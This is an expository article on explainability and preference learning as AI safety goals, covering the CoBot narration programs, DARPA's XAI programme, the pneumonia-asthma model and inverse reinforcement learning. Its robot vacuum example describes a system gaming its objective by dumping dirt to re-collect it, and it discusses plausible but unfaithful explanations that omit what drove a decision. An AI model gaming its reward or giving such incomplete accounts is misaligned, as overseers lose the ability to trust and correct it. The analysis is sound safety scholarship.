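# Explainability as an AI safety goal: systems that explain their decisions and learn human preferences

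## Where the two goals came from, and the basic terms

Explainability, as a goal of AI safety research, means building AI systems that can explain their decisions and actions to people. Preference learning means building systems that infer what people want from what they do, so that nobody has to write all of it down in advance. Engineers had built programs that displayed their reasoning since the 1970s, and economists had long inferred preferences from choices. In 2015, a funder began paying for both as AI safety work, in a single programme.

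### The letter and the grants

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter of a few paragraphs that the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, issued in January 2015. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the founders of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

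*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research that the signatories were asking for and divides the work on robustness into four areas. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not still behave in unwanted ways. Security covers tampering by outsiders, and control covers people's ability to fix a system once it is running. Preference learning bears mainly on validity, since it is a way of getting the specification right. Explanation bears mainly on control, because a person who cannot tell what a running system is doing, or why, will have trouble fixing it.

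Musk pledged $10 million in response to the letter, and the first grants followed in July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The projects highlighted in the announcement include one under Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University on "making AI systems explain their decisions to humans" and three on learning what humans prefer by observing their behaviour. The announcement places some of those three at UC Berkeley and Oxford without naming them, but the project summaries by Stuart Russell and Owain Evans fit the description. Evans's project, for instance, aimed to infer preferences from people who plan badly and act on impulse.

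The list included other related projects, such as Daniel Weld's on keeping planning programs from causing harmful side effects. Francesca Rossi's came closest to joining the two goals. She proposed to build ethical principles into machines that make decisions together with people, and expected shared principles to also help the machines explain their behaviour in terms people understand. Still, explanation was a small part of the whole. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, puts Veloso's grant at $200,000, or about 3 per cent of the money.

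### A vacuum cleaner, and seven terms

Russell and colleagues illustrate the validity problem with an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. A designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot is able to empty its dirt container. The robot then does best by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and vacuuming it up again, so the designer should have asked for a clean floor instead.

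*Alignment* means that a system pursues what its designers or users intend, in new situations as well as tested ones. The vacuum cleaner lacks it, even though it would clean floors well in a test with its container locked. The goals "collect dirt" and "leave the floor clean" lead to different behavior only when the robot can dump the dirt.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a phone app that gives the owner a reason for each trip. When the robot returns to the hall for the fifth time in an evening, the app displays the message "The sensor found dirt there." That message is an *explanation*, an account given to a person of why a system made a particular decision. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a system works inside, whether or not it explains its decisions. If the robot runs on a short program, an engineer can find the line that adds up the dirt collected and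 see the problem without any message. A neural network would be much harder to understand, because the engineer would find only a few million numbers.

The app's message is also *post-hoc*, meaning that it comes after the decision and plays no part in making it. Here, a small separate program selects a reason based on the finished trip and displays it. The system that made the decision can also produce a post-hoc explanation by composing one afterwards.

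An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the decision. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A message blaming the dog would satisfy most dog owners but might have nothing to do with why the robot moved as it did. An explanation can also mislead by omission, even if everything in it is true. The message about the sensor is true, since dirt did draw the robot back, but it is not fully faithful. It leaves out that the robot had emptied its own container in the hall, and that dirt counts towards the total each time the robot picks it up.

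*Oversight* is people's ability to notice what a system is doing wrong, judge it, and correct or stop it. An owner who reads the fully faithful message knows enough to switch the robot off and complain to the manufacturer, but the message alone doesn't make the robot any less misaligned.

### Turning a robot's route into English

Veloso's group worked with the CoBots, wheeled service robots that carry things and escort visitors around Carnegie Mellon's buildings. By 2016 the robots had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres on their own, much of the time out of sight, and the group began to wonder what happened on the way. In a proposal that Kumar reproduces, Veloso promised that people would be able to ask a robot to explain its recommendations or actions and then make any corrections needed. She wanted this so that the robots would be safe and people would accept and trust them. These goals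 can conflict, because an explanation that makes people trust a faulty robot reduces safety.

*Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) describes a program that turns a CoBot's route into English. (Kumar lists the paper among the publications of Veloso's project, though the paper's acknowledgments credit the US Department of Defense.) The program starts from a map of points and edges. Each point p = (x, y, b, z) is a position (x, y) in building b on floor z, and each edge e = ⟨p1, p2, d, t⟩ joins two points a distance d apart and takes time t to travel. People have labelled points as particular places, such as offices, kitchens and elevators. A route consists of a start, a finish, the turning points between them and the straight edges that connect them.

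A roboticist looking for a bug and a visitor walking beside the robot want different accounts of the same trip, so the program has three settings.

| Setting | What it changes | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns and straight stretches; names of rooms and corridors |
| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route; one building or floor; the surroundings of one landmark |
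| Specificity | The amount of detail | A general picture; a summary for each floor; an account of every stretch |

That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible narrations of any one trip. Rosenthal and colleagues work through a trip from office 3201, on the third floor of the Gates building, to office 7416 on the seventh. For a researcher who wants everything, the settings are named places, the whole route and full detail, and the program goes through these steps:

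1. It picks the vocabulary that matches the abstraction setting, in this case the names of rooms, corridors and bridges.
2. It labels each point of the route with the name that the map gives it.
3. It cuts the route down to the part that the user cares about. Here it keeps all of it.
4. It divides the route into segments. For a detailed narrative it merges neighbouring points that share a label, which leaves seven segments: the first office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, the kitchen, another corridor and the last office.
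5. It fills in a sentence template for each segment. The template for corridors and bridges, for example, has a slot for the name and a choice between "went through" and "took". The program chooses the verb at random, to avoid repetition.
6. It joins the sentences with "then".

The result begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues in the same way via elevator, bridge, kitchen and corridor to office 7416.

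For someone who walked along with the robot and only wants to know how far they went on the seventh floor, the program is set to give distances and times, cover one floor, and describe the route in general terms. It discards everything below the seventh floor, treats what remains as a single segment, and adds up the edges to produce "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." The two narrations both describe the same route correctly, though they share almost nothing except the floor number.

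This is interesting for safety because the program has little room to invent anything. Every place name and number in the text comes from the map or the route data, and only the verb can vary, between synonyms. In the terms above, the narration is faithful to the record by construction, so nobody has to test for that separately.

However, the "record" given to the program is the route plan, and Rosenthal and colleagues state that they do not yet distinguish a route the robot will travel from one it has travelled. The guarantee covers only the step from data to words, so a robot that strayed from its plan could produce a fluent past-tense account of a trip it never made, unless somebody fed the actual path into the program.

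The group ran the program on 24 routes at all 36 settings and counted the words and numbers in the output. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words and general pictures between 10 and 18, so the settings do vary the text as intended. The group did not ask anyone to read the texts and then judge or predict anything the robot did, so the experiment does not show what the narrations do for people.

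A larger limit is that the narrations describe what the robot did but not why, and no template has a slot for a reason. The text gives the corridor the robot took, but not the alternatives the planner rejected or what made them worse. The paper opens with an office worker who might want to know why a robot was late. The program could give her the length and duration of the trip, but she would have to guess the reason. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) lists seven questions that people might put to a robot, such as which path it took and what happened by the elevator. Only one, "Why are you late?", calls for a reason. Kumar's article puts choices before reasons, saying that the robots would reveal their choices and "hopefully" the rationale behind them.

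### Answers that a user can check

Two years later, in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, Perera and Veloso (2018) moved from route plans to the robots' log files, which brought the explanations closer to what happened on the trip. A CoBot's software records its estimated position, current task, sensor readings and much else while it runs. Developers normally use such logs to find bugs, but Perera and Veloso used them to answer questions in ordinary English.

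Their program translates each question into an operation on the log plus a set of filters. "What was the farthest you had to travel while delivering a book?" becomes a search for the maximum distance among tasks of the type "delivery" with the object "book". To find the right translation the program looks for the log operation L that maximises

p(L, Ψ | KB) = p(L | KB) · p(Ψ),

where Ψ is the parse of the sentence, that is, a labelling of which words name the operation, the task, the time and so on, and KB is a store of phrases with their meanings. The store keeps a count of how often each phrase has had each meaning, and the probability of a meaning is its share of that count. When a phrase is missing from the store, the robot asks the user what it means and adds the reply.

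Perera and Veloso tried this on 133 questions from 20 people. The program began with an empty store, and by the end it made fewer than two errors in every seven questions, counting each request for help as an error. Misreading a question matters for faithfulness because the user then gets a true answer to a question she did not ask.

If a user asks a robot "How much time did your shortest task take?" and it answers only "42 seconds", she can't tell whether that is right. Perera and Veloso therefore introduced the "checkable answer", which gives the final value and a way to verify that it is consistent. For the shortest task, the robot adds the date and three times: it left office O713 at 1:41:01, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43. The user can subtract the first time from the last to get 42 seconds, and can check the times with anyone who was in the corridor.

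One of the printed examples shows, apparently by accident, how useful this is. When asked for the total time it spent escorting people, the robot answers that it did 14 such tasks in 2,163 seconds, with an average of 145.50 seconds. But 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5, so someone probably swapped two digits. A reader with a calculator can catch the error but can't tell from the answer which figure is wrong. If all the figures came from a faulty log, they would be consistent with one another, and checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem. The answer also refers only to tasks "matching your request" without saying which filters the program applied, so a reader might not notice if the program misread the question but did the arithmetic correctly.

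The questions in this study are again about time and distance, although the logs could have supported other kinds. Perera and Veloso mention that they record whether something is blocking the robot's current path, which an answer to "Why are you late?" would often need to include.

### From visible rules to learned models

The CoBot programs could produce faithful text because people had built the robot's map and planner out of named parts. Older AI systems had the same advantage. An expert system is a program whose makers write down a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, let doctors question it with two commands. If the program requested a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, which required that result. After the program reached a conclusion, the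 doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. These answers were faithful because they showed the rules the program used, and readable because a person had written those rules in a doctor's vocabulary.

Training produces a learned model without anyone writing its rules, by adjusting a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the resulting model represents the world in its own internal terms. An engineer can print a complete trace of a neural network's calculation, but the trace consists of multiplications and additions, and no step can be read as "the patient has a fever" unless someone can show that it represents that. Rule-based systems also had problems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, point out that a summary of such a system's inner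 workings often failed to give users the understanding they needed, and that the systems broke down on messy real-world problems.

### DARPA's six questions

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took up the problem on a much larger scale. According to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency planned the programme in 2015, the year of the Future of Life Institute's grants, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. The two programmes shared a researcher, Veloso, whom *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists on Carnegie Mellon's team.

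DARPA wanted the people who use AI systems to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. The word "appropriately" is important because it means users should distrust a system where it is weak as well as trust it where it is strong. The intended users in the call for proposals included an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to follow her software's recommendation to look into some activity. DARPA's definition of explainable AI therefore requires a system to convey its strengths and weaknesses and how it will behave in future, as well as explain individual decisions.

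DARPA funded three approaches: changing neural networks to learn features people can recognise, using other kinds of model with more readable structures, and probing a finished model from outside to build a simpler approximation of it. Only the third leaves the original model unchanged, and its explanations are post-hoc. DARPA based the plan on the belief that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain. It illustrated this with a graph of accuracy against explainability, labelled "notional" because it showed an expected relationship rather than measured data.

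In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for applicants, Gunning (2016) listed six questions that a user should be able to ask. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern a single decision. "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" concern the system's record and its limits. The last is "How do I correct an error?" A CoBot's narration describes what the robot did, which answers none of these questions.

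DARPA planned to judge explanations by their effect on users: whether they liked the explanation, could predict the system's next action, did their own task better, and trusted the system to the right degree. None of these measures compares the explanation directly with the calculation that produced the decision. A fifth measure, labeled "extra credit", was whether users could find and correct the system's errors. Veloso had proposed building explanations partly to allow such correction. The teams' studies eventually included about 12,700 participants, according to slides on the National Academies website, and found that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough to need them.

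## The argument that explanation makes AI safer

Veloso and DARPA both expected that people who know a system's reasons will be better able to keep it from doing harm. That sounds obvious, but it depends on several separate claims, some much better supported than others. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. People cannot fully write down what they want, so a system can meet its specification and still do wrong.
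2. Tests of a system's outputs miss cases, and knowing its reasons exposes faults that the tests miss.
3. A system can give a faithful account of its reasons.
4. People can understand and assess that account.
5. They can act on it in time.

If all five premises are true, explanations let people catch and correct faults they would otherwise miss. Premises 1 and 2 give the reason for wanting explanations, and both could be true even if no system could give one. Premises 3 to 5 concern whether explanations would let people catch and correct those faults.

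### Meeting the specification and still doing wrong

The first premise rests on the distinction that Russell and colleagues draw between verification and validity. A verification proof has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ,

where φ is a set of assumptions about the world and ψ is the formal requirement. Such proofs exist for some serious software. The core of the operating system seL4, for example, comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, which is a strong guarantee against crashes.

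Even if the proof is flawless, the assumptions φ may be false in the real world, or the requirement ψ may not capture what people want. Both happen with the robot vacuum cleaner. The assumption φ is "the container stays shut", which is false, and the requirement ψ is "collect as much dirt as possible", which the robot meets best by opening the container. Checking the robot against ψ more carefully won't help, because ψ itself is wrong. The designer can't verify ψ either, since, as Russell and colleagues point out, that would take a formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with, and nobody has one.

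The designer can change ψ to "keep the floor clean", which is better, but a robot that pursued only this goal might learn to shut the children out of the living room. Daniel Weld, whom Davey (2017) interviewed for *Explainable AI*, expects systems to keep reaching their objectives in ways their designers did not think of. Kumar (2016) describes the planning programs in Weld's 2015 project in *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*. These programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, but they cannot distinguish harmful side effects from good ones.

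Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need interpretability where the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and calculate with it, but they have no number for whatever an objective leaves out. One of the paper's examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Another is a lender that wants a "fair" model but cannot turn its whole notion of fairness into code.

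They also describe two cases in which people can do without explanations. In the first, errors have no serious consequences. In the second, people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it is imperfect. Their examples include ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Lives depend on collision avoidance, so on this view high stakes create a need for explanation only when there is also a gap between what the designers specified and what people want.

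Doshi-Velez and Kim write that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. This works only if people can recognise a bad reason when they see it, even though they could not have listed it beforehand. Few owners would think to forbid the vacuum cleaner to empty its container onto the carpet, but any owner who learned that it did so to have more dirt to collect would see the problem. It is less clear that people can recognise bad reasons when a decision draws on expertise they lack.

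### White dogs and asthmatic patients

Testing cannot fully make up for an incomplete specification, because nobody can list every situation in which a system doing a complex task might fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a semi-autonomous car, for which engineers may be unable to list all the tests that safety would require.

Weld worries especially about what he calls "unknown unknowns", cases where a system is wrong but highly confident. For example, a program trained to recognise dogs using only pictures of brown and black ones may classify a white dog as "not a dog" with high confidence. Programming the system to ask for help when its confidence is low would not prevent this error. An ordinary test would also miss it if the test pictures came from the same collection and showed only brown and black dogs.

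An explanation might reveal a flaw that tests miss. If the program gave "brown fur" as its main reason for recognising a brown dog, a person could foresee that it would have trouble with a white one. In Davey's interview, however, Weld describes a more modest role for explanation. His group was developing other techniques for finding unknown unknowns, and he expected people to want explanations afterwards, to learn why the system had made those mistakes and why it was so sure. His example is therefore better evidence that tests miss cases than that explanations expose them.

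A better example for the second claim comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the weights. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

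The project was also trying out a less accurate program that learned if–then rules. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the project, the researchers showed this rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. The doctors considered asthma so dangerous in combination with pneumonia that such patients usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in the slides *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

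Invented figures show why it was dangerous to rely on a true pattern. Suppose that 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients die, and that among those with asthma, 5 per cent die with intensive care and 25 per cent would die without it. All the asthmatic patients in the records got intensive care, so a model trained on those records predicts a 5 per cent risk for asthmatic patients, which is below the average. A hospital that relies on the model sends the next asthmatic patient home, where her risk is 25 per cent.

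The accuracy score could not reveal this. To test a model, researchers set aside some of the records and check its predictions against them. In the dataset that Caruana and colleagues reused in 2015, 4,352 of the 14,199 patients were set aside for testing. The asthmatic patients among them had also received the extra care, and most had presumably survived, so a model scored better by rating them low-risk. Removing the dangerous pattern would, if anything, have lowered the score. The fault would appear only once a hospital used the predictions to decide whom to admit, and so changed the care that had made the predictions true. In the notation of verification, φ is "patients get the care they have always got", and using the system makes φ false.

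The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to deal with asthma, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could find and change.

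In this example, often told as a story about an opaque network, the project inferred the network's fault from a second, readable model trained on the same data. Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the asthma rule, while Caruana wrote "probably" in his 2017 slides. The inference is reasonable either way, but it did not rely on an explanation from any network.

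In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the data with a more accurate kind of readable model. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which effects add up, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact about the patient, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts and can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 terms for single facts and 10 for pairs, so a doctor can view the whole model as 56 graphs.

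The asthma graph showed the same pattern as in the 1990s. Doctors can delete the graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other graphs. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits those graphs. Another odd graph led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because all such rates were recorded as zero, meaning "normal".

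These findings are good evidence that reading a model can expose faults that tests miss, but they also show that this depends heavily on what the reader knows. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted their medical knowledge. They would probably have missed a harmful pattern that agreed with medical opinion.

### The case for accuracy alone

Several philosophers argue that people don't need explanations from a system that is accurate enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reviews their arguments and replies to them.

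Alex John London argued in 2019 that it is unwarranted to put explainability ahead of accuracy in medicine where people know little about the underlying causes. Doctors often lack a theory of why a treatment works, but they are not expected to withhold it for that reason. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. If a hospital prefers a readable model to a more accurate one, London argues, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

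Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that three purposes explanations might serve can be achieved without them. A system's reliability gives a doctor justification for believing its output. To address discrimination, people can look for bias in the distribution of outcomes and correct it without examining the model's internal workings. When a doctor and the system disagree, Krishnan suggests, the doctor only needs to know which features the system considered.

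Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold a similar view but set a higher bar for reliability. On their account, which Buijsman also discusses, reliability includes expert knowledge about whether a system's inputs are a sensible basis for its outputs. A program that scored people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail, however well it did on a technical test, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. Reliability in this sense depends partly on what explanations provide, since experts can object to the basis for a system's outputs only if someone knows what that basis is.

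Someone who shares London's view can also answer the pneumonia example. The models correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. The solution would be to establish which question a dataset can answer, test the system on that question, and permit no other use. This is a fair diagnosis of what went wrong, but someone has to notice that the two questions differ, and in this case a rule that people could read revealed the difference.

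The objection also depends on whether readable models are less accurate, and by how much. DARPA drew its graph of the trade-off without data, and Buijsman cites several later studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. On the pneumonia data, the readable model of 2015 reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two standard methods that are hard to read. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model kept most of their advantage. This result may not carry over to other kinds of data. Medical records consist of named facts, like age and temperature, but pictures consist of pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how the 400th pixel affects the output.

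### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman first replies to the critics by assuming, as they do, that outcomes are what matter. He argues that the AI system's accuracy is then the wrong thing to measure, because a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings.

He describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from a program that was right 86 per cent of the time. People without the program got 55.5 per cent right and people with it got 53.9 per cent. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. They could have scored about 86 per cent by always agreeing with it.

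People can also trust a good system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time and clicked less, so they had apparently stopped checking.

Both experiments show that better outputs need not lead to better decisions, but not that explanations would have helped. Buijsman admits that in most studies explanations made little difference to people's decisions. He blames the explanations, which also did not help people predict the system's behaviour, and thinks better ones would do more. Grote likewise focuses on outcomes. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, he argues that opacity in medical models matters in so far as it undermines their performance beyond the cases they were built on, or the decisions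 that clinicians and machines make together.

Buijsman's other argument from outcomes is that explanations help people dispute and fix mistakes they discover later. A man who is refused a loan may accept every fact in his file and still want to dispute the bank's reasoning, but he can't if nobody can tell him what it was. Engineers also need to know the cause of an error to prevent it from happening again. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but many other errors are subtler. Buijsman adds that the hope of targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since even engineers who understand an error often have little choice but to retrain the system on different data.

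He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results overall, despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to avoid it. He also suggests avoiding the dispute by giving opaque systems jobs where nobody needs their reasons. One health insurer has an AI system approve straightforward claims and pass all the others to an employee, who judges them without its help. Every customer whose claim is rejected can then get an explanation from the person who rejected it. A Swedish breast-screening study replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system working independently, and sent a woman for further tests if either the system or the remaining radiologist flagged her scan.

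These arrangements make the decision explainable while the system stays opaque, but they work only if a person makes the decision that someone will want to question. A robot moving around a building alone makes its own decisions, so any explanation has to come from the robot or from people who can study it.

### What people are owed

Buijsman brings together arguments from a second group of philosophers who defend explanation, and notes that these arguments would hold even if an opaque system and an explainable one produced exactly the same outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, meaning that they should be able to present their interests, navigate a system of rules and hold someone to account for mistakes. Bram Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Seth Lazar is concerned with legitimacy,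 since AI systems give some people power over others and those people owe an account of how they use it.

That makes them hard to defeat with evidence about accuracy, but it also limits their support for the safety case. They show that the loan applicant has a claim to an explanation, but not that giving him one makes the bank's system less likely to do harm. It does when his complaint leads someone to find a fault and fix it. A bank might meet some of these demands by publishing the system's objective, error rates and known biases, without explaining its inner workings. Buijsman thinks this would help people challenge the system as a whole but leave them unable to contest the reasoning behind an individual decision.

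### A double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Young (2022) reports a psychological study by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who attribute the demand for transparent algorithms to a mistaken belief that people understand how other people decide.

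In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the objection that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects this argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

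For safety, the second premise looks like the weak one. Even if a doctor is as opaque as a neural network, her colleagues know a good deal about her that they don't know about the network. She has been to medical school and is very unlikely to believe that asthma protects people from pneumonia. If she does have a strange belief, it affects her own patients, whereas a model installed in a hundred hospitals will make the same mistake in all of them. People may therefore have good reason to ask more of the model, even if it is no harder to understand than she is.

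People sincerely give reasons that had little to do with what they did, and an AI system could do the same and sound just as natural. Buijsman answers that others can still judge a human explanation on its merits, and that the practice of explaining important decisions has probably survived because it improves those decisions. This is plausible, but it is a guess about people, and it does not show that explanations from AI systems will also improve decisions.

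### Three premises that need experiments

The vacuum cleaner and the pneumonia data strongly support the first two premises, and the main objections don't refute them, at least where a problem is incompletely specified and mistakes have serious consequences. Neither example shows that a neural network can faithfully explain its reasons. Unlike a CoBot's narration, an explanation of a learned model is not faithful by construction, whether a separate method or the model itself produces it.

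How much of a model people can take in depends partly on its size. A doctor can go through 56 graphs in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same type, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would have to return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. This is a sensible way to explain a prediction, but a reader who sees only those six could miss a pattern like the asthma rule, which was dangerous because it lowered the predicted risk.

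An explanation that arrives after the asthmatic patient has gone home comes too late to help her, though it may help the next patient. Weld wanted systems to get a person's approval before carrying out an unfamiliar kind of plan, which would give people time to object. Each approval would also take time, and people who approve a long series of harmless plans may stop reading them.

An explanation helps stop a fault only if it reports the fault faithfully and people understand it and act in time, so weakness at any step limits what the others can achieve. Suppose explanations faithfully report 80 per cent of faults, people understand 80 per cent of those reports, and they act in time on 80 per cent of the ones they understand. They would then stop about 51 per cent of the faults (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are invented, and the real ones will differ between systems, users and tasks.

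Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers mostly judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed studies in which experts use explanations in their real work, and cheaper ones in which ordinary people predict a model's output from an explanation and an input. They also allowed for tests without people, which use a formal stand-in for interpretability such as the number of terms in a model, but mainly once studies with people had validated the stand-in. Researchers have to test whether explanations are faithful, whether people understand them and whether people can act on them in time.

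## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Preference learning and explanation are both needed because people cannot fully write down what they want. If the robot vacuum cleaner's designer can't state the right objective, the robot might be able to infer it by watching its owner. She never empties the dustpan back onto the carpet when she sweeps, so the robot could learn not to put dirt back after collecting it.

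A system that learns human preferences usually represents them as a reward function, which assigns a number R(s, a) to each action a in each state s. A higher number means the person wants that outcome more, and the value of a sequence of events is the sum of its numbers. Designers ordinarily write R by hand, but in preference learning a program estimates it from data.

The same owner drops crumbs under the breakfast table every morning. A robot that assumed she wanted everything she did would conclude that she likes crumbs there. To avoid this, its model needs a second part that describes how her wants lead to her actions and where her actions fail to match them. A preference model is therefore a kind of explanation of a person's decisions, one that divides her behaviour into wants and mistakes. Like an explanation of a machine's decisions, it can be plausible without being faithful to how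 the decisions were made.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that collects the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, which they called inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the behaviour was optimal, worked out the set of all reward functions that would make it optimal, and gave three algorithms for the problem.

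More than one reward function always fits the observed choices. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. But a function that gives zero reward to everything also fits, because it makes no action better than any other, and that function is useless.

Since nobody behaves optimally, later methods allow for error. The usual way is to assume that people choose noisily, with a probability that depends on how much better one option is. For options A and B with rewards rA and rB,

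P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB))).

Here b measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. At b = 0 she picks at random, and as b grows she comes closer to always picking the better option. For any positive b, she is most likely to make a mistake when the two options are almost equally good, which seems right for many everyday choices.

Suppose the owner chooses the robot's quiet programme, A, over its fast one, B, on 88 per cent of evenings. The formula gives 88 per cent whenever b(rA − rB) = 2, which is true for many different combinations of b and rA − rB.

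| b | rA − rB | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | She wants quiet much more than speed, and chooses a little carelessly |
| 2 | 1 | She wants quiet somewhat more than speed, and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −2 | She wants speed, and systematically chooses against her own wants |

The rows with b = 1 and b = 2 both imply that she wants quiet. The size of the gap would matter only if the robot had to weigh her wants against someone else's. With b = −1 the inference is reversed, and a robot that acted on it would run the fast programme every evening to please her.

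Watching her for longer would not help, because flipping the sign of b and of every reward leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, however many options and evenings there are. We reject b = −1 because we assume that people mostly choose what they want, a sensible assumption that doesn't come from the data.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function R plus a "planner" p, which represents all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The planner turns R into a policy π, a rule for what she does in every situation, so that p(R) = π. They suppose that an observer knows π perfectly, and so can predict everything she will do.

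Even this observer can't tell what she wants. For every reward function R, including absurd ones, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it is given.

That planner looks contrived, and the obvious reply is to prefer the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any pair that reproduces her behaviour must contain the information in π, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of π alone. These three pairs are barely longer than that:

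- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does in each situation, and always fails.

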